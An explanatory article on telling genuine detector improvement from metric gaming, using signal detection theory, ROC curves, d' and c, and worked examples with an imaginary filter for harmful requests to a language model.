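# How to tell real improvement in a detector from gaming of its metrics

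## What makes one detector better than another?

A detector is any procedure that flags some cases and lets the rest pass. Radiologists who read mammograms act as detectors, as do spam filters, airport scanners and software that blocks harmful requests to a language model (an AI system that answers in text). The evidence in all these jobs is ambiguous. Tumours and healthy tissue, for example, can look alike on a mammogram. Any detector therefore makes two kinds of mistakes, missing real cases and flagging harmless ones.

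People who build, buy or regulate detectors have to decide whether a new version is better than the old one, usually from a reported number such as the share of cancers found or harmful requests blocked. That number can rise because the detector has become better at distinguishing cases it should flag from cases it shouldn't, or because it flags more readily, which also produces more false alarms. Finding out which happened takes a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

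### Four outcomes and two rates

Call a case that has the property sought a positive, and a case that lacks it a negative. For a request filter, a harmful request is a positive and a harmless one a negative. Each case ends in one of four ways:

| | Flagged | Let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (harmful request) | Hit | Miss |
| Negative (harmless request) | False alarm | Correct pass |

In medicine and machine learning, the same four cells are called true positive and false negative (upper row) and false positive and true negative (lower row).

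The hit rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Clinicians call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity", while machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall". Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean how well an observer can tell positives from negatives, for which "discrimination" is a less ambiguous term.

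Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A filter that flags every request has a hit rate of 100%, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless request. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, includes an exercise with a low hit rate. A construction worker sues his employer, claiming that noise on the site has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a tone on only 10% of the trials that contain one, which looks like deafness, but he also reports a tone on 50% of the silent trials. A totally deaf man would answer both kinds of trial alike, so the gap suggests that he hears the tones and denies them.

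Two more quantities depend on where the detector is used. The base rate is the share of positives among the cases the detector is run on. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same.

### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at every reading of 30 or more is using a threshold of 30. The two groups overlap between 10 and 40, so any threshold in that range will lead to some mistakes. Lowering the threshold catches more diseased eyes but also misdiagnoses more healthy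 ones.

A request filter works the same way. Most of the arithmetic that follows uses a simple imaginary filter that gives every request a score. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The filter flags every request that scores above its threshold.

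With the threshold at 1.5, the filter flags 69.1% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.0, with no other change, raises those rates to 84.1% and 15.9%. The hit rate has risen by 15 points, but the filter has not improved, because every request still gets the same score as before.

Other thresholds give other pairs:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
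| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Each row is an operating point, the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these points for every possible threshold, with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. A detector that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, since it flags positives and negatives equally often. The better a detector separates positives from negatives, the further its curve bows towards the upper left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

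Changing the threshold moves the operating point along one curve. Reaching a higher curve requires changing the scores so that positives and negatives overlap less. Suppose an engineer retrains the imaginary filter so that harmful requests score 2.5 on average instead of 2. With the threshold back at 1.5, the hit rate is 84.1%, the same as the old filter's with the lowered threshold, but the false-alarm rate stays at 6.7%. Anyone who looks only at the hit rate can't tell the retrained filter from the old one with its threshold lowered.

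The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Whatever threshold is used, the original filter has an AUC of 0.92 and the retrained one has 0.96.

Swets and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with mammography. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would raise those figures to 95 and 50, with no change in the radiologist's ability to read the image.

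Swets and colleagues distinguish a detector's accuracy from the usefulness of its decisions, and they treat a well-chosen threshold as a real gain in usefulness. The threshold should be lower when positives are more common or when missing one is worse. Lowering it is therefore not improper, but reporting the result as better detection is a mistake.

The choice of threshold should depend partly on how common harmful requests are, because that affects precision, the share of flags that are correct. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the original filter at a threshold of 1.5 flags 691 harmful requests and 601 harmless ones, a precision of about 53%. At a threshold of 1.0, it flags 841 harmful requests and 1,428 harmless ones, and precision falls to 37%. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, the same filter at a threshold of 1.5 flags 69 harmful requests and 661 harmless ones,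 a precision of 9.5%.

### Putting numbers on discrimination and caution

Often nobody publishes the scores, and all that an outsider has is one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with such decisions, offers two measures for this situation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

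d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination. The second measures reluctance to flag: positive values mean a cautious detector, negative values a trigger-happy one.

For any share, the function z gives the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(50%) = 0. About 84.1% lies below 1, so z(84.1%) = 1, and about 6.7% lies below −1.5, so z(6.7%) = −1.5. The z of a hit rate is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold lies below the average positive. The z of a false-alarm rate is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold lies below the average negative. It is usually negative, because the threshold usually lies above the average negative.

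For the original filter at a threshold of 1.5:

- z(69.1%) = 0.5 and z(6.7%) = −1.5
- d' = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0
- c = −½ (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.5

And at a threshold of 1.0:

- z(84.1%) = 1.0 and z(15.9%) = −1.0
- d' = 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0
- c = −½ (1.0 − 1.0) = 0

The 15-point jump in the hit rate changes c but not d'. If the threshold is t, the average harmful request lies 2 − t above it and the average harmless one 0 − t. The difference between these is d', and t cancels out, leaving 2, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Their mean with the sign changed is c, which equals t − 1, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups. Stanislaw and Todorov use the same pair of bell curves with the threshold at 0.5 and get c = −0.5. The retrained filter, with 84.1% hits and 6.7% false alarms, has a d' of 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5.

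The mammography figures pass the same check fairly well. At 80% and 20%, d' is 1.68; at 95% and 50%, it is 1.64, while c goes from 0 to −0.82. Nearly all of the change is in readiness to flag, and the small difference in d' is no more than one would expect from round numbers chosen for illustration. This holds only if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores do not always do.

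The formulas need only a record of decisions, not access to a hidden score, so they are easy to apply in new settings. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count a language model's refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and its refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, study whether models know when to call a software tool. On one benchmark (a standard set of test cases), gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate), at 0.65 and 0.64. They discriminate about equally well, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, many of them wrongly, so the two models need opposite corrections.

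When scores are available, a simpler precaution is to adjust the thresholds until two detectors have the same false-alarm rate and then compare their hits. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this with monitors that look for signs of harmful prompts. It set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many benign prompts as the model itself had refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught. At these thresholds, the monitors no longer had an advantage over the model's own refusals.

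### Where the distinction came from

The practical need goes back to the Second World War, when crews had to decide, for example, whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. According to *Statistical Decision Theory*, a history of these ideas, groups at MIT and the University of Michigan combined the engineering with the study of human judgement at about the same time. At Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations (Acoustics Today, 2021). David Green and John Swets extended that work, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard reference.

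Before then, psychologists measured hearing or sight by finding the faintest stimulus that a person would report. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that this method mixes up what the person can sense with how willing the person is to say "yes". Discrimination tends to be fairly stable, but willingness shifts with the instructions, how often a signal occurs, and the penalties for each kind of mistake. Changing the instructions can therefore make someone's hearing seem to change when it hasn't.

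Radiologists had run into the same problem. In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that his colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which people found disturbing and mysterious. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this happened partly because some radiologists were readier than others to call an image positive. They also cite factory inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still see faults as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them. A remedy for reluctance would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

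### Metric gaming

Metric gaming is when a detector's reported metric rises but the detector gets no better at telling positives from negatives on the cases that matter. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate tricks, because the metric is equally misleading in both cases. It happens in four ways.

- Moving the threshold: the developer makes the detector flag more or less readily and reports the error rate that got better.
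- Exploiting the test set: the test cases are easier than those in real use, or the detector has met them before, or they carry some giveaway feature that real cases lack.
- Exploiting the labels: the record of which cases are truly positive contains mistakes or gaps, and the detector earns credit for agreeing with them.
- Selecting the best of many versions: a team tries version after version on the same test and publishes the top score, part of which is luck.

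Calculating d' and c guards only against a moved threshold. If test cases have leaked into the training data, the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls, which raises d'. Swets (1988) recognized this difficulty when comparing the accuracy of systems as different as medical imaging, weather forecasting and the polygraph. He considered his measure of accuracy sound, but the values it produced often needed qualification because the test data were of uncertain quality.

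## If one error rate falls and the other stays put, is the detector better?

Suppose a developer reports that a new version of a request filter catches 84.1% of harmful requests, up from 69.1%, and still flags 6.7% of harmless ones. If these are the true rates over one fixed population of requests, the new version is better at that false-alarm rate, and a lowered threshold can't explain the gain. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the reported rates meet that condition.

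### Why the answer is normally yes

Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, and it also raises the false-alarm rate if any harmless requests score between the old threshold and the new one.

As long as harmless requests occur at every score, each false-alarm rate on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one hit rate. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the old filter's hit rate is 69.1%. A version that reaches 84.1% at the same false-alarm rate is directly above the old curve, whereas changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve. The same reasoning applies when the hit rate stays fixed and the false-alarm rate falls. At a hit rate of 84.1%, the old filter's false-alarm rate is 15.9%, so a version with a false-alarm rate of 6.7% is directly to the left of the old curve.

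The gain is worth having. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the new version catches 150 more of them with no extra false alarms, which raises precision from 53% to 58%.

All this assumes that the population of requests stays the same. Suppose the developer leaves the filter unchanged, but the harmful requests in the second test are blunter and score 2.5 on average instead of 2. With the threshold still at 1.5, the old filter records 84.1% hits and 6.7% false alarms, the same figures that looked like progress. To rule this out, the developer has to run both versions on the same requests.

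### Tests with no room for false alarms

Even when both versions of a detector are tested on identical requests, a lower miss rate with an unchanged false-alarm rate doesn't show improvement if no harmless request in the test scores near the threshold. Moving the threshold then leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. This is a ceiling effect, because performance on the harmless requests is already too close to perfect for the error rate to reflect the change.

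In the running example, harmless requests score 0 on average. We can treat them as borderline requests, such as a novelist asking how a poison works or a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Suppose we replace them with 500 easy requests for things like recipes and holiday plans, which score −2 on average with the same spread, and keep the harmful requests the same.

| Threshold | Hit rate | Expected false alarms among 500 easy requests | False-alarm rate on borderline requests |
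|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 0.1 | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 0.7 | 15.9% |

Lowering the threshold still raises the hit rate by 15 points, but the expected number of false alarms stays below one. In 51% of such tests, the filter wouldn't flag any easy requests at either threshold. The developer could then truthfully report that the hit rate rose from 69.1% to 84.1% with no false alarms before or after. But the filter would refuse about 79 of every 500 borderline requests, up from about 33.

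Calculating d' doesn't help here. Using the true rates, d' for the easy test is 4 at both thresholds. But a measured false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z, so analysts commonly add half a false alarm to the count and one request to the total. Zero out of 500 becomes 0.5 out of 501, for which z is about −3.1. With that correction, d' appears to rise from 3.6 to 4.1. This half-point gain comes entirely from the lowered threshold, yet it is as large as the gain from real retraining in the running example.

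Including a few hard cases in the test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the easy ones dilute them. If 50 of the 500 harmless requests are borderline and 450 are easy, lowering the threshold raises the expected number of false alarms from about 3.4 to 8.5. The false-alarm rate on borderline requests rises by more than nine percentage points, but the overall rate rises only from 0.7% to 1.7%, which a reader might dismiss as negligible. Reporting the two groups separately shows the larger rise.

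The reverse problem occurs when the harmful test requests are too blatant. Suppose a developer wants to reduce over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and raises the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5. The false-alarm rate on borderline requests drops from 15.9% to 6.7%. To check that safety hasn't suffered, the developer tests the detector on 500 crude demands for help with violence, which score 5 on average. The expected number of misses rises from about 0.02 to 0.1, so the measured hit rate is almost certainly 100% before the change and very probably still 100% after it, even though the hit rate on ordinary harmful requests has fallen from 84.1% to 69.1%.

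An evaluator can easily check whether a test has this weakness by lowering the old detector's threshold and seeing whether the false-alarm rate on the test goes up. If it barely moves, an unchanged false-alarm rate for the new version means very little, since the same test would also miss an unannounced threshold shift. To check an unchanged hit rate, the evaluator can raise the threshold and see whether hits go down.

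### What a coin flip can do

Even if the test contains enough hard cases, the new operating point must beat both the old one and any others that operators could reach without improving the detector's ability to tell cases apart.

If the old filter tosses a fair coin for every request and uses a threshold of 1.5 on heads and 1.0 on tails, its rates are the averages of the rates at those two thresholds, which gives 76.6% hits and 11.3% false alarms. The coin toss is unrelated to the content of the request, so it adds no information.

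Scott, Niranjan and Prager, in *Realisable Classifiers*, prove the general rule. Given two detectors, or one detector at two thresholds, a weighted coin can reach any operating point on the straight line between them. The weight follows from the false-alarm rate that the operator wants:

share of cases sent to the readier detector = (target rate − lower rate) / (higher rate − lower rate)

For a target of 9%, the filter would use the lower threshold on 25% of requests, since (9 − 6.7) / (15.9 − 6.7) = 0.25. That gives a hit rate of about 73%.

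Suppose a new version catches 74% of harmful requests at an 11.3% false-alarm rate. It is worse than the old filter, even though it catches more than the old filter did at a threshold of 1.5 and raises fewer false alarms than the old filter did at 1.0. At the same 11.3% false-alarm rate, the old filter catches 76.6% if a fair coin picks between those two thresholds, and 78.5% if the threshold is set to about 1.21.

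Adding random flags can also raise a filter's hit rate along with its false-alarm rate. If the filter at 1.5 flagged a random tenth of the requests that it now lets pass, its hit rate would rise from 69.1% to 72.2%, and its false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 16%. A new version with a hit rate no higher than 72.2% at that false-alarm rate therefore performs no better than the old filter with random flags added.

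Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, turn this into a standard for comparing any number of detectors. They plot every operating point that the existing detectors can reach, plus two trivial ones, flagging nothing (0% hits, 0% false alarms) and flagging everything (100% of both). A string stretched tightly over the top of these points would trace the ROC convex hull, and choosing randomly between operating points can reach every point on it. Provost and Fawcett show that a detector can have the lowest expected cost, under some base rate and some pair of error costs, only if it has a point on this hull. In one of their illustrations, four detectors each have a full ROC curve, but two of the curves never touch the hull, so those two detectors are unnecessary if the other two are available.

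The old detector's ROC curve sometimes sags below the straight line between two of its points. In that stretch, choosing at random between the thresholds for those two points, with the right odds, gives more hits at the same false-alarm rate than the curve does. This qualifies the argument that the new detector is better, since its point may be directly above the old curve but still below that line.

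Scott and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They generated artificial cases with a single measured feature and made the two classes alternate in several humps along its scale. A simple model with one cut-off can't follow such a pattern, and its ROC curve had steps. The researchers used 5,000 test cases to find the hull, then applied the coin-flip rule to 5,000 more. Without retraining the model, they got hit rates close to the hull and above the model's own curve.

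They repeated the exercise on 7,200 records of patients tested for thyroid disease, merging the diagnoses into "adverse" and "benign". They used two simple systems, each based on a different single feature from the records. On 1,700 records not used to build the systems or find the hull, random mixtures again performed as the hull predicted. Anyone who compared a mixture with only one of the systems could have reported more hits at the same false-alarm rate and called it better detection.

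An operator may welcome such a gain if it is acceptable to treat two identical cases differently at random. A developer who claims better discrimination has to show an operating point above the ROC convex hull.

### The most that the evidence allows

A dent in the curve is a sign that the detector's scores are in the wrong order, with some lower-scoring cases more suspicious than higher-scoring ones. Correcting the order can bring a larger gain than using a coin flip to choose between two thresholds, and neither method requires new evidence.

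Take a crude filter that scores requests by their alarming vocabulary and sorts them into three groups. Medical and historical questions contain many alarming words, so they tend to land in the middle. People who disguise a harmful request avoid such words and land at the bottom. The made-up figures are:

| Score | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
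| High | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Medium | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Low | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |

The likelihood ratio for a range of scores is the share of harmful requests that score in that range divided by the share of harmless requests that do. A ratio of 5 for high scores means that a high score is five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. By this measure, a low score is stronger evidence that a request is harmful than a medium score is.

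Suppose the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 50%. An ordinary threshold flags the high and medium groups and catches 60% of harmful requests. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging the high group plus a random four-ninths of the other requests catches 72%, and flagging the high group plus a random 80% of the low group catches 82%.

No rule that uses only these three groups can beat 82% at that false-alarm rate. For every 10 points of false alarms, flagging the high group adds 50 points of hits, flagging the low group adds 8, and flagging the medium group adds 2.5. The best rule therefore flags the high group first, then the low group, and then the medium group, until it reaches the allowed false-alarm rate. A rule that flags any of the medium group while part of the low group is unflagged could get more hits at the same false-alarm rate by flagging more of the low group instead.

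Neyman and Pearson (1933) established the Neyman–Pearson lemma for statistical tests in general in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* describes a test based on the likelihood ratio as "most powerful" among all tests with the same significance level. For a detector, power is the hit rate and the significance level is the false-alarm rate. Flagging cases in order of their likelihood ratio, and using a weighted coin to decide ties, therefore gives the highest possible hit rate at every false-alarm rate. No detector using the same evidence can have an ROC curve that rises above the resulting one.

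*Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock, 2020) shows that if a detector compares a score with a threshold and its curve has no dents, that curve is the limit, the best possible for that score. If the curve does have dents, the better curve can be built from it, even without knowing how the scores are distributed. With real data, the limit can only be estimated. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves From Likelihood Ratio* (2022) compares ways of estimating it from samples. In its simulations, a maximum-likelihood method was considerably more accurate than counting the two kinds of error separately, especially when one class had few cases.

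Reordering the scores does improve the detector, because positives and negatives overlap less afterwards, but a given score can be improved this way only once. In the running example, reordering can't help at all. The likelihood ratio for a request that scores x is e^(2x − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1.0, about 2.7 at 1.5, and always rises with the score. The old filter's curve is therefore the limit for that score. A version that reaches 84.1% hits at 6.7% false alarms on the same requests must be using something in their text that the old score left out, which is the most that an unchanged false-alarm rate can show.

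### Better at one setting or at every setting

A point above the hull shows that the new detector is better somewhere. Buyers with a different base rate or different costs may want to run it at another threshold, and for them the result may not hold. The average cost of a detector's errors per case is:

base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

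If the new ROC curve lies nowhere below the old one, the new detector is at least as good for every buyer. It can match any false-alarm rate the buyer used before with at least as many hits, so the total cost of errors can't go up. If the old curve rises above the new one somewhere, even when the new detector can choose at random between thresholds, then the old detector has a lower total cost for some combination of base rate and error costs.

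The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general theory of comparing sources of evidence. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if it allows every result that the other allows, in every decision problem. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, several ways of ranking evidence agree, and the two error rates, which testers can measure, are enough to express them. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, gives a proof that it is enough to check choices between two actions, such as flag and pass, at every relative weight of the two errors. The ranking does not depend on the base rate.

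Blackwell also proved that, for two states, the less informative source is equivalent to the more informative one with noise added. In the running example, the retrained filter's scores average 2.5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every score by 0.8 changes the averages to 2 and 0 and the standard deviation to 0.8. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 then brings the overall standard deviation back to 1, the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, so the scores follow the same distributions as the original filter's. Anyone who has the retrained filter can therefore imitate the original, so they can never be worse off than they would be with the original.

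Many pairs of detectors can't be ranked this way. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples*, call such a ranking a demanding condition, especially when each case provides only one observation. In an example they discuss from earlier work by Azrieli, an all-or-nothing detector identifies half of the cases with certainty and gives no information about the rest, while a steady detector gives a verdict on every case and is right 90% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of zero, the all-or-nothing detector catches 50% of positives and the steady one catches none. At a rate of 10%, the all-or-nothing detector catches 60% and the steady one 90%. Which is better depends on how many false alarms the buyer can accept and how many independent observations the detector gets of each case. With enough observations, the all-or-nothing detector becomes at least as good at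 every false-alarm rate.

An ordinary redesign can also produce crossing curves. Suppose a developer replaces the original filter with one that is excellent on blatant requests but erratic on disguised ones. Harmless requests still score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests now score 3 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2.

| False-alarm rate | Original filter's hit rate | Redesigned filter's hit rate |
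|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| 6.7% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 30.9% | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| 50.0% | 97.7% | 93.3% |

A report that covers only the 6.7% row would show an eight-point gain at an unchanged false-alarm rate. That gain is real for anyone who runs the filter at that rate, but at a 30.9% false-alarm rate the same redesign loses four points.

Which side of the crossing matters depends on how much damage a miss does compared with a false alarm. The example again has 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and each filter uses its own best threshold. If a miss does as much damage as two false alarms, the original filter's errors are equivalent to about 1,160 false alarms and the redesigned filter's to about 810. If a miss does as much damage as 30 false alarms, the totals are about 4,700 and 5,900, so the original filter is the better choice.

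Provost and Fawcett describe a similar reversal, with five negatives for every positive. One detector is best when both kinds of error are equally bad, and another is best when a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. They argue against naming a single best detector before anyone knows the conditions of use. In fraud detection, for instance, costs and base rates shift from month to month.

One published operating point isn't enough to tell whether the curves cross. Suppose outsiders know only that the retrained filter reaches 84.1% hits at 6.7% false alarms. They could guarantee 88.2% hits at 30.9% false alarms by randomly flagging some of the items it passes, which is less than the 93.3% the original filter reaches there. The retrained filter actually reaches 97.7% at that false-alarm rate, but outsiders would need a second measurement to know that. Developers who want to claim a general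 improvement should publish the whole curve, or at least the hit rates at several false-alarm rates that buyers might choose.

Even an ROC curve that is higher everywhere shows only that a detector has better error rates. Weber (2010) notes that in breast-cancer testing, the ROC curve for MRI lies above that for mammography, but MRI cannot be considered a substitute. Neither error rate includes the price of a test or the time it takes, for example.

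### What has to hold

If one error rate falls, the other stays the same, and the new operating point lies above the old hull, concluding that the detector discriminates better still requires six assumptions.

1. Both versions faced the same mix of cases. Blunter positives or milder negatives would change the rates on their own.
2. The test included cases near the threshold, on the side where the error rate stayed put. An unchanged false-alarm rate needs borderline negatives behind it, and an unchanged hit rate needs subtle positives.
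3. The labels were correct. If harmful requests carry the label "harmless", for example, the filter collects false alarms for catching them.
4. The developer fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. Otherwise the threshold can slide into a gap that exists only in the test. With 20 harmless requests from the running example, there is about a one-in-four chance that none scores between 1.1 and 1.5. The developer could then lower the threshold from 1.5 to 1.1 and gain 12 points of hits with no extra false alarms on the test.
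5. The difference was larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of test cases and the number of versions that the team tried.
6. The test cases resembled those the detector will meet in use. A gain that depends on a giveaway feature of the test, or on items the detector saw in training, will not carry over.

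## What do other joint movements of the error rates show?

A detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate can each fall, stay the same or rise, so there are nine possible combinations. The interpretations in the table below assume that the labels are correct and that any change is too large to be due to chance.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Natural reading | Main rival reading | What has to hold for the natural reading |
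|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Better discrimination | Easier test | Both versions faced equally hard cases |
| Falls | Stays | Better discrimination | Lower threshold, no borderline negatives in the test | Some negatives score near the threshold |
| Falls | Rises | Lower threshold | Lower threshold plus a gain or loss in discrimination | The new point lies on the old ROC curve |
| Stays | Falls | Better discrimination | Higher threshold, no subtle positives in the test | Some positives score near the threshold |
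| Stays | Stays | No change | Gains and losses that cancel, or a change at other thresholds | The two ROC curves agree at other thresholds too |
| Stays | Rises | Worse discrimination | Lower threshold, no subtle positives in the test | Some positives score near the threshold |
| Rises | Falls | Higher threshold | Higher threshold plus a gain or loss in discrimination | The new point lies on the old ROC curve |
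| Rises | Stays | Worse discrimination | Higher threshold, no borderline negatives in the test | Some negatives score near the threshold |
| Rises | Rises | Worse discrimination | Harder test | Both versions faced equally hard cases |

Both error rates can stay the same even when the detector has changed. If a developer replaced the original request filter with the redesigned one at the point where their curves cross, they would report no difference, although the two filters perform differently at other thresholds.

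### Both error rates falling, or both rising

Moving the threshold can't lower both error rates, since it trades one against the other. If both rates fall on the same set of cases, the new version is better at that operating point, unless the old detector could have matched those rates by choosing randomly between two thresholds. This is possible where the old detector's ROC curve has a dent.

An easier test has the same effect on the numbers. Blunter harmful requests can raise the original filter's hit rate from 69.1% to 84.1% with no change to the filter. If the harmless requests are also blander, scoring −0.5 on average instead of 0, the false-alarm rate falls from 6.7% to 2.3%. Together, these changes raise d' from 2 to 3, because the new requests are easier to tell apart.

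A harder test can hide progress in the same way. Suppose a developer improves the filter and also switches to a harder test. On that test, the improved filter gives harmful requests an average score of 1.5 and harmless ones 0.5. At the same threshold, it catches 50% of harmful requests and flags 15.9% of harmless ones, so both error rates are worse than before. The old filter might have done even worse on the new test, but to find out, the developer needs a working copy of it to run on that test.

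### Opposite movement

When one error rate falls and the other rises, the directions alone don't show whether the detector improved. Suppose three successors to the original filter each catch 84.1% of harmful requests, up from 69.1%, but flag 12%, 15.9% and 20% of harmless requests, up from 6.7%. All three have fewer misses and more false alarms than the original. The one that flags 15.9% is just the old filter with a lower threshold. The one that flags 12% discriminates better than the old filter (its d' is 2.2), and the one that flags 20% discriminates worse (1.8).

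Biggerstaff (2000), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, offered a graph that can settle some of these comparisons from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per detector. It uses two likelihood ratios:

positive likelihood ratio = hit rate / false-alarm rate

negative likelihood ratio = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A higher positive likelihood ratio is better, as is a lower negative likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds that a case is positive by the positive ratio gives the odds after a flag, and multiplying them by the negative ratio gives the odds after a pass.

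If a detector's hit rate rises from 70% to 80% while its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%, its positive likelihood ratio falls from 7.0 to 5.3, so a flag is weaker evidence that a case is positive. Its negative likelihood ratio also falls, from 0.33 to 0.24, which makes a pass stronger evidence that a case is negative. With 1,000 positives among 10,000 cases, precision drops from 44% to 37%, and the share of positives among the cases that pass drops from 3.6% to 2.5%.

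To draw the graph, mark the old operating point on the ROC plot and run two straight lines through it. The line from the lower left corner has a slope equal to the positive likelihood ratio. Call it the flag line. The line to the upper right corner has a slope equal to the negative likelihood ratio. Call it the pass line. Together they cut the plot into four regions:

| Where the new point falls | Flags | Passes | Verdict |
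|---|---|---|---|
| Above both lines | Stronger evidence | Stronger evidence | Better |
| Below both lines | Weaker evidence | Weaker evidence | Worse |
| Above the flag line, below the pass line | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence | None |
| Below the flag line, above the pass line | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence | None |

The verdict "worse" follows from the coin-flip rule. The flag line joins the old point to flagging nothing, and the pass line joins it to flagging everything. The old detector can reach any point on the segments between them by making some decisions at random. A new version below both lines does worse than the old detector could do this way.

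The verdict "better" assumes that the old ROC curve has no dents. A curve without dents can't rise above the flag line to the right of the old point, or above the pass line to the left of it, so a new point above both lines must lie above the old curve. Bandos, Rockette and Gur (2010) used the same assumption in *Use of likelihood ratios for comparisons of binary diagnostic tests* to work out when two sets of yes-or-no results must come from different ROC curves. They also supplied statistical tests, because likelihood ratios from a sample can differ by chance.

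When the two error rates move in opposite directions, the ratios can sometimes still show whether the detector improved. If the detector had gone from 70% hits and 10% false alarms to 85% and 12%, its positive ratio would have risen to 7.1 and its negative ratio would have fallen to 0.17, an improvement despite the extra false alarms. If it had instead gone to 72% and 20%, the ratios would have been 3.6 and 0.35, both worse than before.

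We can't tell from this graph whether the actual change, to a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, made the detector better or worse. If the old detector's curve has no dents, its hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 15% could be anywhere from 71.7% to 100%. No version with a false-alarm rate above 14.3% could qualify as better on this graph, because even a perfect hit rate would leave its positive ratio below 7.

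A pure threshold shift normally ends up in one of the regions without a verdict. Lowering the threshold makes each flag weaker evidence and each pass stronger evidence, and raising it does the opposite. Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, give examples from forecasts of whether a crop will need protection against disease:

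| Forecast | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 39.0% | 1.0% | 39.0 | 0.62 | 2.05 |
| Middling | 83.3% | 15.6% | 5.3 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| Eager | 94.4% | 34.4% | 2.7 | 0.085 | 1.99 |

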